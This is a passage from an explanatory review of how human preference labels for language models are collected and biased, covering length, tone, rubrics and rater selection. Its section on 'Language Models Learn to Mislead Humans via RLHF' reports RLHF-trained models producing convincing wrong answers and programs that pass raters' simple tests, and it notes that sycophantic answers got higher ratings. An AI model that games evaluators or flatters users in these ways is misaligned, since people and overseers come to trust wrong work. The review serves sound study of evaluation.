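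Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run either way, since good answers may simply sound more assured. In the newer *PRISM-X* study, Kirk and colleagues used an LLM to score how far each model committed to clear positions instead of hedging. Taking clear positions had no detectable effect on people's ratings and only a slight effect on which model they ranked first. These conversations were largely about personal values, controversies and emotions, where a firm view may put people off as often as it reassures them. The study also measured what people liked, whereas the earlier finding concerns the errors they noticed, so both results could be right.

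### Do time limits and checking tools matter?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters limited time to find a clear right answer. In one task, 35 experienced readers were given a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, so reading an average one in full would have required more than 1,200 words a minute, several times normal reading speed. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it.

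The researchers compared small models before and after RLHF. Training raised the share of answers that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly changed how many were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted the wrong answer this often:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
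| Passages, with a reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness alone does not explain the raters' errors, since they earned more for correct decisions, used the full three minutes on the passages, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). But they were not very accurate even before the model was trained. In the first passage task, they were wrong 42.9% of the time, when guessing would have made them wrong half the time. After training, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

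A checking tool helps raters catch only the errors they use it to look for, and training can produce answers with other errors. In a pilot study for the programming task, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests the rater wrote. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely on their tests even more.

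Wen and colleagues, however, gave every programmer this tool and every rater on a given task the same time limit. Their experiment can't show how much worse people would do without the tool, or how much better with more time. To measure the effect of time, they would have needed to give raters different limits on the same task. The questions were certainly answerable, because groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the benchmark's correct answers. Wen and colleagues suspect that public votes are even more vulnerable, because anonymous, untrained users may spend only about a minute on each one.

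*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* has since cast serious doubt on the claim about training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut most of each story before the model received it. They estimate that the model lacked the information to find the right answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the researchers fixed these problems in one of the passage tasks and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

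This is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary training would have misled people as much. It isn't decisive, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The harmful pattern also disappeared with the newer model even when they put the cuts back, although accuracy then stayed near chance. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

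The criticism does not overturn an important result for human evaluation. Real people who had the passage in front of them and were rewarded for being right accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers in that sample, regardless of how the model came to write them so convincingly.

### Can statistics take style out of the score?

Length is the surface feature with the most evidence. In *PRISM-X*, people began each trial by choosing among four first replies of around 300 characters each. Every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so a reply 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would beat it about 61% of the time. First replies are useful for measuring this effect because in a longer conversation people may also draw more text from a model they already like.

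LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a statistical correction for such effects in August of that year. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. They measured the length of each answer and counted its headings, bold passages and lists. They then compared the two answers on each feature. For length, the comparison is

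z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where z is 0.02, but they matter a good deal between answers of 20 and 40, where it is 0.33. The differences then enter the Bradley–Terry model as extra terms:

log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

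Each γ measures how much one feature sways voters, and the fitting procedure estimates it together with the models' scores. Suppose A's answers are always twice as long as B's, and A wins 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If votes on other pairs give a γ of 0.6 for length, length accounts for 0.2 of this, and the remaining 0.21 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Adjusting for length therefore cuts A's lead from 70 Elo points to about 36.

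After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had placed surprisingly high in the 2024 ranking, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first place on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

This analysis still relies on votes that people happened to cast. The regression estimates γ mostly from cases in which the same two models' answers differ in length by different amounts. But a model may write a longer answer when it has more to say. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps could make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute to length an improvement that came from the reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore call for randomised trials.

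Style control remains part of Arena's method. Arena's *FAQ* lists it as an extension of the Bradley–Terry ratings, and Arena's published ranking code includes it. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emotional tone. But in August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and made the uncorrected scores the default for its search ranking while it studied the difference. That was sensible, and the problem isn't limited to search. Using one γ for length means assuming that extra text sways voters equally on every kind of prompt, when it may help in a tutorial and annoy someone who wanted a yes or no.

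Other companies correct for different things. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Correcting for loading time makes sense in a ranking of answers, because the wait has nothing to do with what an answer contains. But a customer choosing a product might well want to know which model is faster.

### When length and layout are part of the quality

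Someone following a recipe needs numbered steps, and someone comparing five phones is better off with a table than with five paragraphs. A longer answer may be better because it covers an exception that the shorter one leaves out. In these cases, correcting for length or formatting removes some of the quality the vote was supposed to measure.

*PRISM-X* found that, with length held constant, the best predictor of a high rating was specificity, meaning concrete content tailored to the user. Each extra point on a ten-point specificity scale went with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, so people weren't responding only to length. Sycophancy, such as flattery and unjustified agreement, also went with higher ratings, at 2.3 points per step. Longer answers tended to score higher on both specificity and sycophancy, so a preference for length can include a liking for detail and flattery.

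The researchers also compared their models with and without a correction for length. With the correction, a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences lost much of its advantage over the standard one, while a model tuned to each individual kept a significant lead. A third model, which received a description of the user in its prompt, had ranked badly, mostly because its replies were short. Anyone who saw only the uncorrected results might have concluded that people disliked that kind of personalisation.

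Corrected and uncorrected scores therefore estimate different things. An uncorrected score estimates which answers people choose as the models write them, which is what matters to someone who will use a model as it comes. A corrected score estimates which answers people would choose if the answers matched on a few measured features. This is more useful to a developer who plans to set the length and format anyway, since a short instruction can often change both. But the corrected score depends on which features the analyst chooses. Correcting for emotional tone, for example, treats it as a distraction rather than as part of an answer's quality.

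### Designs that separate detail from padding

To find out whether extra length is useful, researchers have to vary it themselves. They could have a model write a short and a long answer to each prompt and ask people to compare the two, which measures the combined effect of the added content and the added words. An editor could then pad the short answer to the length of the long one without adding information, and other people could compare the padded version with the original short answer.

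Suppose people choose the long answer 62% of the time in the first comparison and the padded one 55% of the time in the second. In log-odds, the total effect is 0.49, of which padding accounts for 0.20. The remaining 0.29 is a reasonable estimate of the value of the added content, and would by itself give a win rate of about 57%. The same method works for tone. An editor could write the same claims in a cautious and an assertive voice, which would avoid the content changes that complicate Hosking and colleagues' results. For formatting, the editor would only need to add or remove headings, bold text and lists.

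Headings may help people find what they need, so rewriting answers can't show whether a preference for tidy formatting is superficial. To find out, researchers need a measure other than the vote, such as how well people follow the instructions or answer questions about the topic with each version. The formatting is useful if it helps people find the right information faster, but if they prefer the formatted version and do no better with it, they may simply enjoy reading it.

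Varying the time and the tools would show whether raters use length as a substitute for checking. Researchers could randomly give some raters three minutes and others half an hour with access to reliable sources. Consider two possible outcomes for pairs in which the longer answer is no more accurate:

| Longer answer's win rate in three minutes | In half an hour with sources | Likely explanation |
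|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | Raters took length as a sign of accuracy |
| 65% | 65% | Raters like longer answers for some other reason |

The researchers could test this explanation further by planting known errors in some of the long answers and counting how many each group found. If the second group found the errors and still chose the longer answers, more checking time wouldn't change the labels.

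A simpler option is to limit how much length varies. The original PRISM study instructed its models to stay under 50 words, partly for this reason and partly to reduce the raters' workload. This makes comparisons fairer, but the labels then can't show which model writes the best long answer.

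## What does the rubric put into the label?

Researchers who worry that raters will reward length or a confident tone can use a rubric to tell them what to look for instead. But someone has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one matters. Two people who agree about every strength and weakness of two answers can still write rubrics that favour different answers. The label therefore reflects the rubric writer's priorities as well as the rater's reading of the answers.

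### How weights pick a winner

Most scored rubrics work by addition. In the usual form, which *ExecRubrics* (2026) sets out for LLM judges, each criterion carries a number of points, and the score is

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / total positive points

Here w is the number of points for a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. Other rubrics grade each quality on a scale, but the arithmetic is much the same.

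Suppose someone asks whether a common painkiller is safe to take with their blood pressure tablets. Answer A is correct and covers the exceptions, but it is dense. Answer B is easy to follow but leaves out an exception. All the raters agree on these scores out of ten:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Total with 70% of the weight on accuracy | Total with 50% on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
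| Answer B | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

A wins if accuracy gets more than four-sevenths of the weight (about 57%), and B wins if it gets less. For a question about medicines, most people would probably want accuracy to count for more than that. For a child's question about why the sky is blue, an even split might be sensible.

Equal weights are a choice too. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), LLM judges that use rubrics typically give every criterion the same weight, so how much a quality counts depends on how many criteria cover it. If a rubric has one criterion for accuracy and three for clarity (short sentences, plain words and useful headings), clarity makes up 75% of the score, even if nobody decided that it was three times as important as accuracy.

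The paper's own objection is that some criteria are much harder to judge than others. A judge can check an answer's format or length almost with certainty, but not its tone or helpfulness. Giving hard-to-judge criteria less weight should make scores more repeatable, but it risks moving the score towards whatever is easy to check, which may matter least to the user.

Adding up scores also lets minor strengths make up for a serious fault. *ExecRubrics* points out that a weighted sum assumes that criteria contribute independently and linearly. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and only the one requiring a safe dose is essential. An answer that recommends an unsafe dose but meets the other four criteria scores 80%, beating an answer that recommends a safe dose but meets only two of the others, which scores 60%. A better rule would bar any answer with an unsafe dose from winning,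 whatever its total.

Even without points, naming a quality may draw raters' attention to it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters gave short written reasons for their choices, and the researchers counted words associated with different qualities. The guidelines for coding tasks asked raters to consider whether the code had enough comments. Raters mentioned the amount of text in 38.0% of their reasons on coding tasks, compared with 31.3% on general ones. The researchers think the guidelines probably caused the difference. That is plausible, but raters might mention length more often for code even without that instruction. Testing this would require giving randomly chosen raters different guidelines for the same tasks.

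### Whose standard is the rater applying?

Instructions can ask raters for their own view or ask them to apply a standard that someone else has written. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. A descriptive task surveys raters' opinions, while a prescriptive task suits a company that needs a model to enforce a particular policy. The researchers consider neither approach better in general, but argue that a dataset is of little use for either purpose if its creators never decided which they wanted.

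They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

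Asking about "criteria" made no difference by itself. Raters given only a short definition disagreed as much as those giving their personal view, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the raters with the short definition tended to fall back on their own opinions. The same could easily happen with chatbot answers. In the web-page study by Chen and colleagues, for instance, the rubric had only a line or two on each quality, which may have left raters to set most of the standard themselves.

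The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply detailed rules consistently, but not that the rules define hate speech well. A low kappa is a problem to fix when annotators are applying a written standard, but when they are giving their personal views, the disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to learn.

Some recent projects explicitly ask for the rater's own view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told 3,603 raters in five countries, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions didn't present personalisation as desirable. The study was about whether people want personalised answers, so if the instructions had praised personalisation, the labels might only have reflected that praise.

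A standard can also enter the label without a scored rubric. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters chose between pairs of long research reports and wrote at least a sentence explaining each choice. Before starting, each rater had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. The researchers say this was meant to give raters a shared understanding of four qualities, not to enforce a single taste. But the test would favour people who share the researchers' judgment. Someone who agrees with them on 90% of pairs has a 96% chance of passing at the first attempt, while someone who agrees on 70% has a 24% chance. The stored label records only which report the rater chose, not how raters were selected.

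### Judging on someone else's behalf

Raters can also judge for someone whose tastes they may not share. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", in which people informally try models on their own tasks. Six graduate students compared coding answers on behalf of two imagined users, a novice who wanted clear, detailed explanations and an advanced developer who wanted concise, technical ones. The researchers told the students that correctness was not the criterion.

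That instruction makes sense because the project used automatic tests to check the code separately. If only one answer passed the tests, it won outright. Otherwise, weighted judgments of qualities such as clarity and tone decided the winner. This is one way to stop a well-written but faulty program from winning. But a developer who took the students' labels without the instructions or the tests could end up training a model to write pleasant explanations of code that doesn't work.

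The students found it hard to judge for someone else. Several said they sometimes skimmed long answers and relied on rules of thumb, and couldn't always tell whether an answer met a technical preference they didn't share or understand. Pairs of students agreed about the overall winner 94% of the time on average for ordinary benchmark prompts, but 40% of the time for prompts rewritten to fit the imagined user. The researchers call the 40% figure inconclusive because it comes from only eight comparisons. The 94% figure is probably too high, since the researchers had selected shorter answers on which at least two LLM judges agreed.

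The project's larger experiment, which used LLM judges instead of people, shows how much the choice of user can matter. The judges compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, on programming problems worded the same for every user. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time when they judged for a beginner and 91% when they judged for an advanced developer. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor.

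Real people may not divide so neatly by expertise, because the researchers wrote these user descriptions to represent different levels of it. When they built another profile from an advanced coding channel on YouTube, GPT-5.1 won only 28% of the time on 25 problems. The presenter is an expert but also values simple explanations for an audience. An instruction to "judge for an expert" would therefore leave a lot for the rater to guess.

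### Fifty-one lawyers, with and without a rubric

The most direct comparison of rubrics with overall choices comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The study's 30 tasks resembled work at large American firms, such as rewriting a contract clause in a client's favour or finding weaknesses in a court motion.

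To compare rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, the researchers needed a standard of quality independent of both. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including depth of analysis, completeness and handling of ambiguity. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs, without a tie option. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, with two to 26 criteria. The criteria awarded points for substance, structure and style, and deducted points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

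The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices:

| | Rubric scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| How often the higher-level answer won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rank correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with the order that the lawyers' judgments imply. With three items and no ties, it is

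ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4

The correct order scores 1, swapping two neighbours scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. Random orders average 0. The lawyers' choices therefore put the levels in the right order on most tasks, while their rubric scores did only a little better than random ordering.

The win rate is a better guide than the correlation to the quality of a single label, and its gap is much smaller. The correlation gap is larger because the researchers pooled all the judgments on a task before ranking the levels, with about 17 choices for each pair of levels. If 17 independent votes are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each vote is right 54.2% of the time. Pooling can therefore widen a 13-point gap between single judgments to nearly 30 points.

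Choosing between answers was also quicker than using the rubric, probably because a lawyer with a rubric had to work through a list of criteria for every answer. Popp and colleagues, by contrast, found comparisons slower than direct ratings.

### Why did the rubrics do so badly?

Yang and colleagues compared pairs of answers from different quality levels on a single criterion, and both answers received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. The excellent answer received more points than the intermediate one in only 14.1% of comparisons, and fewer in 10.5%. For example, if a criterion gives a point for mentioning a filing deadline, two memos that mention it both get the point, even if only one explains what happens if the client misses it.

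The rubrics may also have measured the wrong things for this test. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% related to the six qualities they had varied, though most of those were about completeness. A rubric with more criteria on depth or judgment might have done better. So the result is strong evidence against using these rubrics to rank these answers, but much weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

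Deductions made little difference to the lawyers' rankings, but a great deal when GPT-5.4 used the same rubrics:

| Level | Average points earned | Average deductions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent answers earned the most points but lost so many to penalties that they finished with the lowest total, perhaps because they were longer and gave GPT-5.4 more to penalise. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, compared with 37% when the deductions were included.

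### How much of the lawyers' advantage was length?

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who chose by length alone would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones.

To test this, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

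The researchers then divided the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assumed that being shorter hurts an answer as much as being longer helps it:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 94%.

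The model implies that the excellent answer would have won 57.0% of the time if both answers had been equally long. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the figures aren't strictly comparable, because the length test covered only pairs with an excellent answer and nobody repeated it with rubric scores, which length may also have affected. Still, longer answers may explain a good part of the choices' lead over the rubric scores.

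The longer versions may have contained useful analysis as well as padding, so the lawyers weren't necessarily fooled. But they may have used a rule of thumb, responding to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, they favoured the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

How well the intended order reflects quality is also uncertain. "Excellent" describes what the researchers asked Claude for, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 checks. The researchers chose levels that were hard to tell apart so that the choices wouldn't be trivially easy. But if some "good" answers were better than the "excellent" answers they were paired with, a lawyer who noticed would be marked wrong. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience matched the intended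 order in 74% of their choices, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. If the order reflected what experts value, we would expect the more experienced lawyers to match it more often. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the intended order as the truth.

### What does it mean for a rubric to be accurate?

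*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics written by people with rubrics written by a model. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets. For each prompt, two experts independently wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists.

In a small human study, two raters judged 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric. The researchers ran the same test with Google's Gemini as the judge:

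| Judge | Human-written rubrics | Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

The figures are accuracy scores, and guessing would score 50%. The 31-point gap between the human raters' results is too large to be sampling error over 100 pairs, but two people are too few to show how raters in general would respond. Neither of them judged the pairs without a rubric, so we also can't tell whether the human-written rubrics raised accuracy or the machine-written ones lowered it.

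Zhang and colleagues also used unusual pairs. They looked for complicated prompts, faulty reasoning, and cases where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. A rubric that draws attention away from presentation should be especially useful on such pairs, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary ones.

"Accuracy" here means matching a stored human preference label. The researchers don't describe deriving these labels from their rubrics, so the 92.0% isn't circular in that sense. But the labels came from earlier protocols with their own raters and guidelines. The result shows that the human-written rubrics led two people to the same verdicts as those protocols, but not that the verdicts were right.

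If reference labels come from a rubric, accuracy measures only how well a rater applies that rubric. Suppose a researcher produces the labels with a rubric that always favours the answer with more headings. Anyone who counts headings will be 100% accurate. If the researcher then switches to a rubric that has nothing to do with headings, the accuracy of a rater who still counts them will drop to about 50%.

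A case in *RubricBench* shows that conflicting rubrics can both be reasonable. A user typed, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", but gave no interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and did the calculation. The human-written rubric required the model to notice the missing rate and ask for it, so the first answer won. The machine-written rubric checked the calculation, so the second won. Zhang and colleagues treat the machine's verdict as a failure, and an answer that invents a rate can mislead. But some users would prefer a quick estimate with a clearly stated assumption. A rater who faithfully followed either rubric would be wrong under the other.

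### What can each method miss?

The best argument for rubrics is that other people can inspect them. Röttger and colleagues note that people can review, challenge and reject the belief in a written standard. Someone who dislikes the rule about interest rates can point to it and propose another. When raters only make an overall choice, there is no written rule to dispute, and the reasons they write afterwards may be unreliable, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests.

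Separate scores for each criterion are also reusable. If a hospital stores the accuracy and clarity scores for the two answers about painkillers, it can later give accuracy 70% of the weight and recalculate the winner without hiring more raters. It couldn't do this if it had stored only "B preferred".

The case for overall choices is that nobody can list every quality in advance. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise persuasive force or good strategic judgment but would struggle to write criteria for them. A rubric can also leave two answers tied. In another *RubricBench* case, two answers about drinking water met every criterion, and an LLM judge chose between them using a consideration that wasn't in the rubric. Human raters would presumably have to do the same.

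The drawback of an overall choice is that raters can also reward qualities nobody wanted to count. A lawyer can favor a memo for its length just as freely as for its shrewd argument. A rubric offers only partial protection, because a rater's general impression can influence the score on every criterion, as seems to have happened when Hosking and colleagues' raters marked errors.

Overall choices are therefore the better option for predicting which answer people will pick. Rubrics are better when an answer must meet particular requirements, such as recommending a safe dose, or when someone will have to justify the result. Many projects could afford to collect both on at least some pairs, and could then estimate how raters actually weigh the criteria:

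log-odds of choosing A = β₁ × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + β₂ × (clarity of A − clarity of B)

In the painkiller example, A is 3 points ahead on accuracy and 4 behind on clarity. If raters choose A half the time, 3β₁ must equal 4β₂, which puts four-sevenths of the weight on accuracy. A rubric that weights the two equally would then give accuracy less weight than the raters do. A real estimate would need many pairs, and the researchers should vary whether raters choose or score first, since the first task could influence the second. They should also read the pairs where raters consistently prefer the answer with the lower rubric total. Some of these will reveal a quality that the rubric left out, and others may show only that raters preferred the longer answer.

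## Whose judgment does the label record?

The label depends on who applies the rubric. Suppose 70% of one group find a chatbot's joke offensive, compared with 30% of another. If four-fifths of the raters come from the first group, 62% of the raters will call the joke offensive. If four-fifths come from the second, only 38% will. A majority vote would therefore give opposite labels in the two cases, even though every rater answers sincerely and follows the same instructions.

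### Four sources of raters

Developers mostly collect preference labels from four kinds of people. Crowd workers do short tasks from an online marketplace, while contractors stay with one project long enough to learn its rules. Domain experts judge work from their own profession, and volunteers vote on responses while using a free chatbot.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, paid crowd workers on Amazon's marketplace to rate short stories. For work on a professional level, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, hired people from 44 occupations to compare products such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The table sets these two projects beside the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues and Arena's volunteers:

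| Raters | Example | Selection | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Karpinska and colleagues | Approval rate, number of past tasks, country | None |
| Contractors | Ouyang and colleagues | Screening test | Detailed instructions, shared chat room with the researchers |
| Experts | Patwardhan and colleagues | At least four years in the job, video interview, background check | Training and a quiz |
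| Volunteers | Arena | None in advance | None |

Paying per story can reward careless reading. Karpinska and colleagues paid $0.20 per story, which comes to about $14 an hour at 50 seconds each. A worker who spends 70 seconds on a story earns about $10 an hour, and one who spends 13 seconds earns about $55. One worker's median time was 13 seconds. Amazon's records showed an average of six minutes for the same person, because workers can accept many tasks at once and leave them open.

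The usual filters do little about this. *Style Over Substance* (2023) accepted only workers in the United States who had completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. But Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more, since the people who post tasks rarely reject anything. When Karpinska's team required a 99% rate and 10,000 past tasks, about a third of the ratings still came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story.

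*Style Over Substance* also limited each worker to 20 judgments, which stops a few very fast workers from supplying most of the labels but means that nobody gets much practice. The English teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on what each score meant.

Volunteers have an advantage over paid raters because they usually wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to guess what a customer meant from the prompt alone. However, researchers know very little about the volunteers. Kirk and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena's data lack stable user identifiers and detailed information about users. If the votes change from one year to the next, researchers therefore can't easily tell whether people have changed their minds or different people are voting.

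### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

Ouyang and colleagues documented their selection of contractors unusually well. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompts, and wrote replies to delicate requests. Applicants also said which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging, which the researchers asked because they couldn't legally hire by demographic group. The researchers completed the flagging and ranking tasks themselves and looked for applicants who agreed with their labels at least 75% of the time, though they didn't apply this cutoff rigidly.

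*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes agreement with experts as a standard criterion for choosing which raters to keep. This is a sensible way to exclude people who don't read the answers, but it also excludes careful readers whose tastes differ from the experts'.

Suppose half the applicants prefer short answers, as the researchers do, and half prefer detailed ones. Many pairs have an obvious winner, so the first group agrees with the researchers on 80% of pairs and the second on 60%. If applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 pairs to be hired, about 80% of the first group pass and 13% of the second. People who prefer short answers then make up 86% of those hired. On pairs that differ only in length, the short answer would get half the votes from all applicants, but it gets 86% from those hired.

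Researchers who hire raters for sharing their idea of a good answer can truthfully report that the raters agree with them. But that agreement is not evidence that the idea is widely shared, because the researchers selected for it.

Ouyang and colleagues write that their model is partly aligned to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. Of the 19 raters who replied to their survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American, at 17%.

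The researchers also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. If screening had mainly removed careless people, we would expect the screened group to agree more. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the second group produced no training labels and may have judged easier pairs. But it provides no evidence that choosing raters for their agreement with researchers made them more consistent with each other.

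The circularity gets worse if the same people also judge the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls that "perilous", because a good result would show only that the model had learned to please those raters. It would be safer to screen applicants on tasks with checkable answers, such as spotting a planted error. The researchers could then measure how often the raters' preferences match their own without having selected for agreement.

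### Do experts see what crowd workers miss?

Karpinska and colleagues collected human-written stories for 200 prompts and had GPT-2, a model from 2019, write its own. Crowd workers and three English teachers scored them from 1 to 5 on four qualities. GPT-2's stories often wandered away from the prompt, so relevance should have been an easy quality to judge:

| Raters | Human stories | GPT-2 stories | Gap |
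|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one kind of story at a time | 3.46 to 3.71, depending on the day | 3.44 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Crowd workers, both kinds side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 | 0.79 |
| Teachers, one kind of story at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 | 1.28 |

A researcher who used crowd workers in the most common way might have concluded that GPT-2 stuck to a prompt about as well as people did. The teachers saw a large difference, and so did three other teachers hired later through a freelance website.

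But expertise doesn't explain all of the difference between the groups. When crowd workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the gap between their scores for the two was more than half as large as the teachers' gap. The teachers also had more practice, because the same three people scored all 200 human stories and then, a week later, the GPT-2 stories. The researchers used new crowd workers for each experiment, and most scored only one or two stories. A fairer test of expertise would give both groups the same amount of practice.

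Hiring crowd workers didn't save much money. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers and $187.50 with the teachers. Dropping every worker with a median time under 40 seconds would also have removed an average of 42% of the crowd's ratings, raising the cost of each usable rating.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers whether a person or a model had written a passage. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, no better than guessing. In a sample of their reasons, comments about form, such as spelling and tone, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer, and others as a sign of a machine.

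The researchers then tried three kinds of quick training on new groups of workers: detailed instructions, practice with feedback, and practice on pairs of human and machine texts. All three raised accuracy a little, but to no more than 55%. Only the improvement from practice with feedback was statistically significant overall, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

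A reader who can't tell who wrote a story can still know whether they enjoyed it, so the finding is more worrying for labels meant to record accuracy or usefulness. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes evidence that crowd workers judge some qualities adequately but find usefulness and repetition very hard to assess. These studies used models from 2021 or earlier. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in grammar and style, so a quick reading probably reveals even less about whether the content is right.

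### When the experts disagree

Experts who take their time still disagree a good deal. In GDPval, graders judged work from their own occupation without being told who had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement between two graders as

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

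Agreement averaged 70.8%, counting a win paired with a tie as half an agreement. Graders choosing at random among the three verdicts, with equal probability, would average 56%, so the chance-corrected figure is about 0.34. If random graders never chose ties and chose wins and losses equally often, it would be about 0.42.

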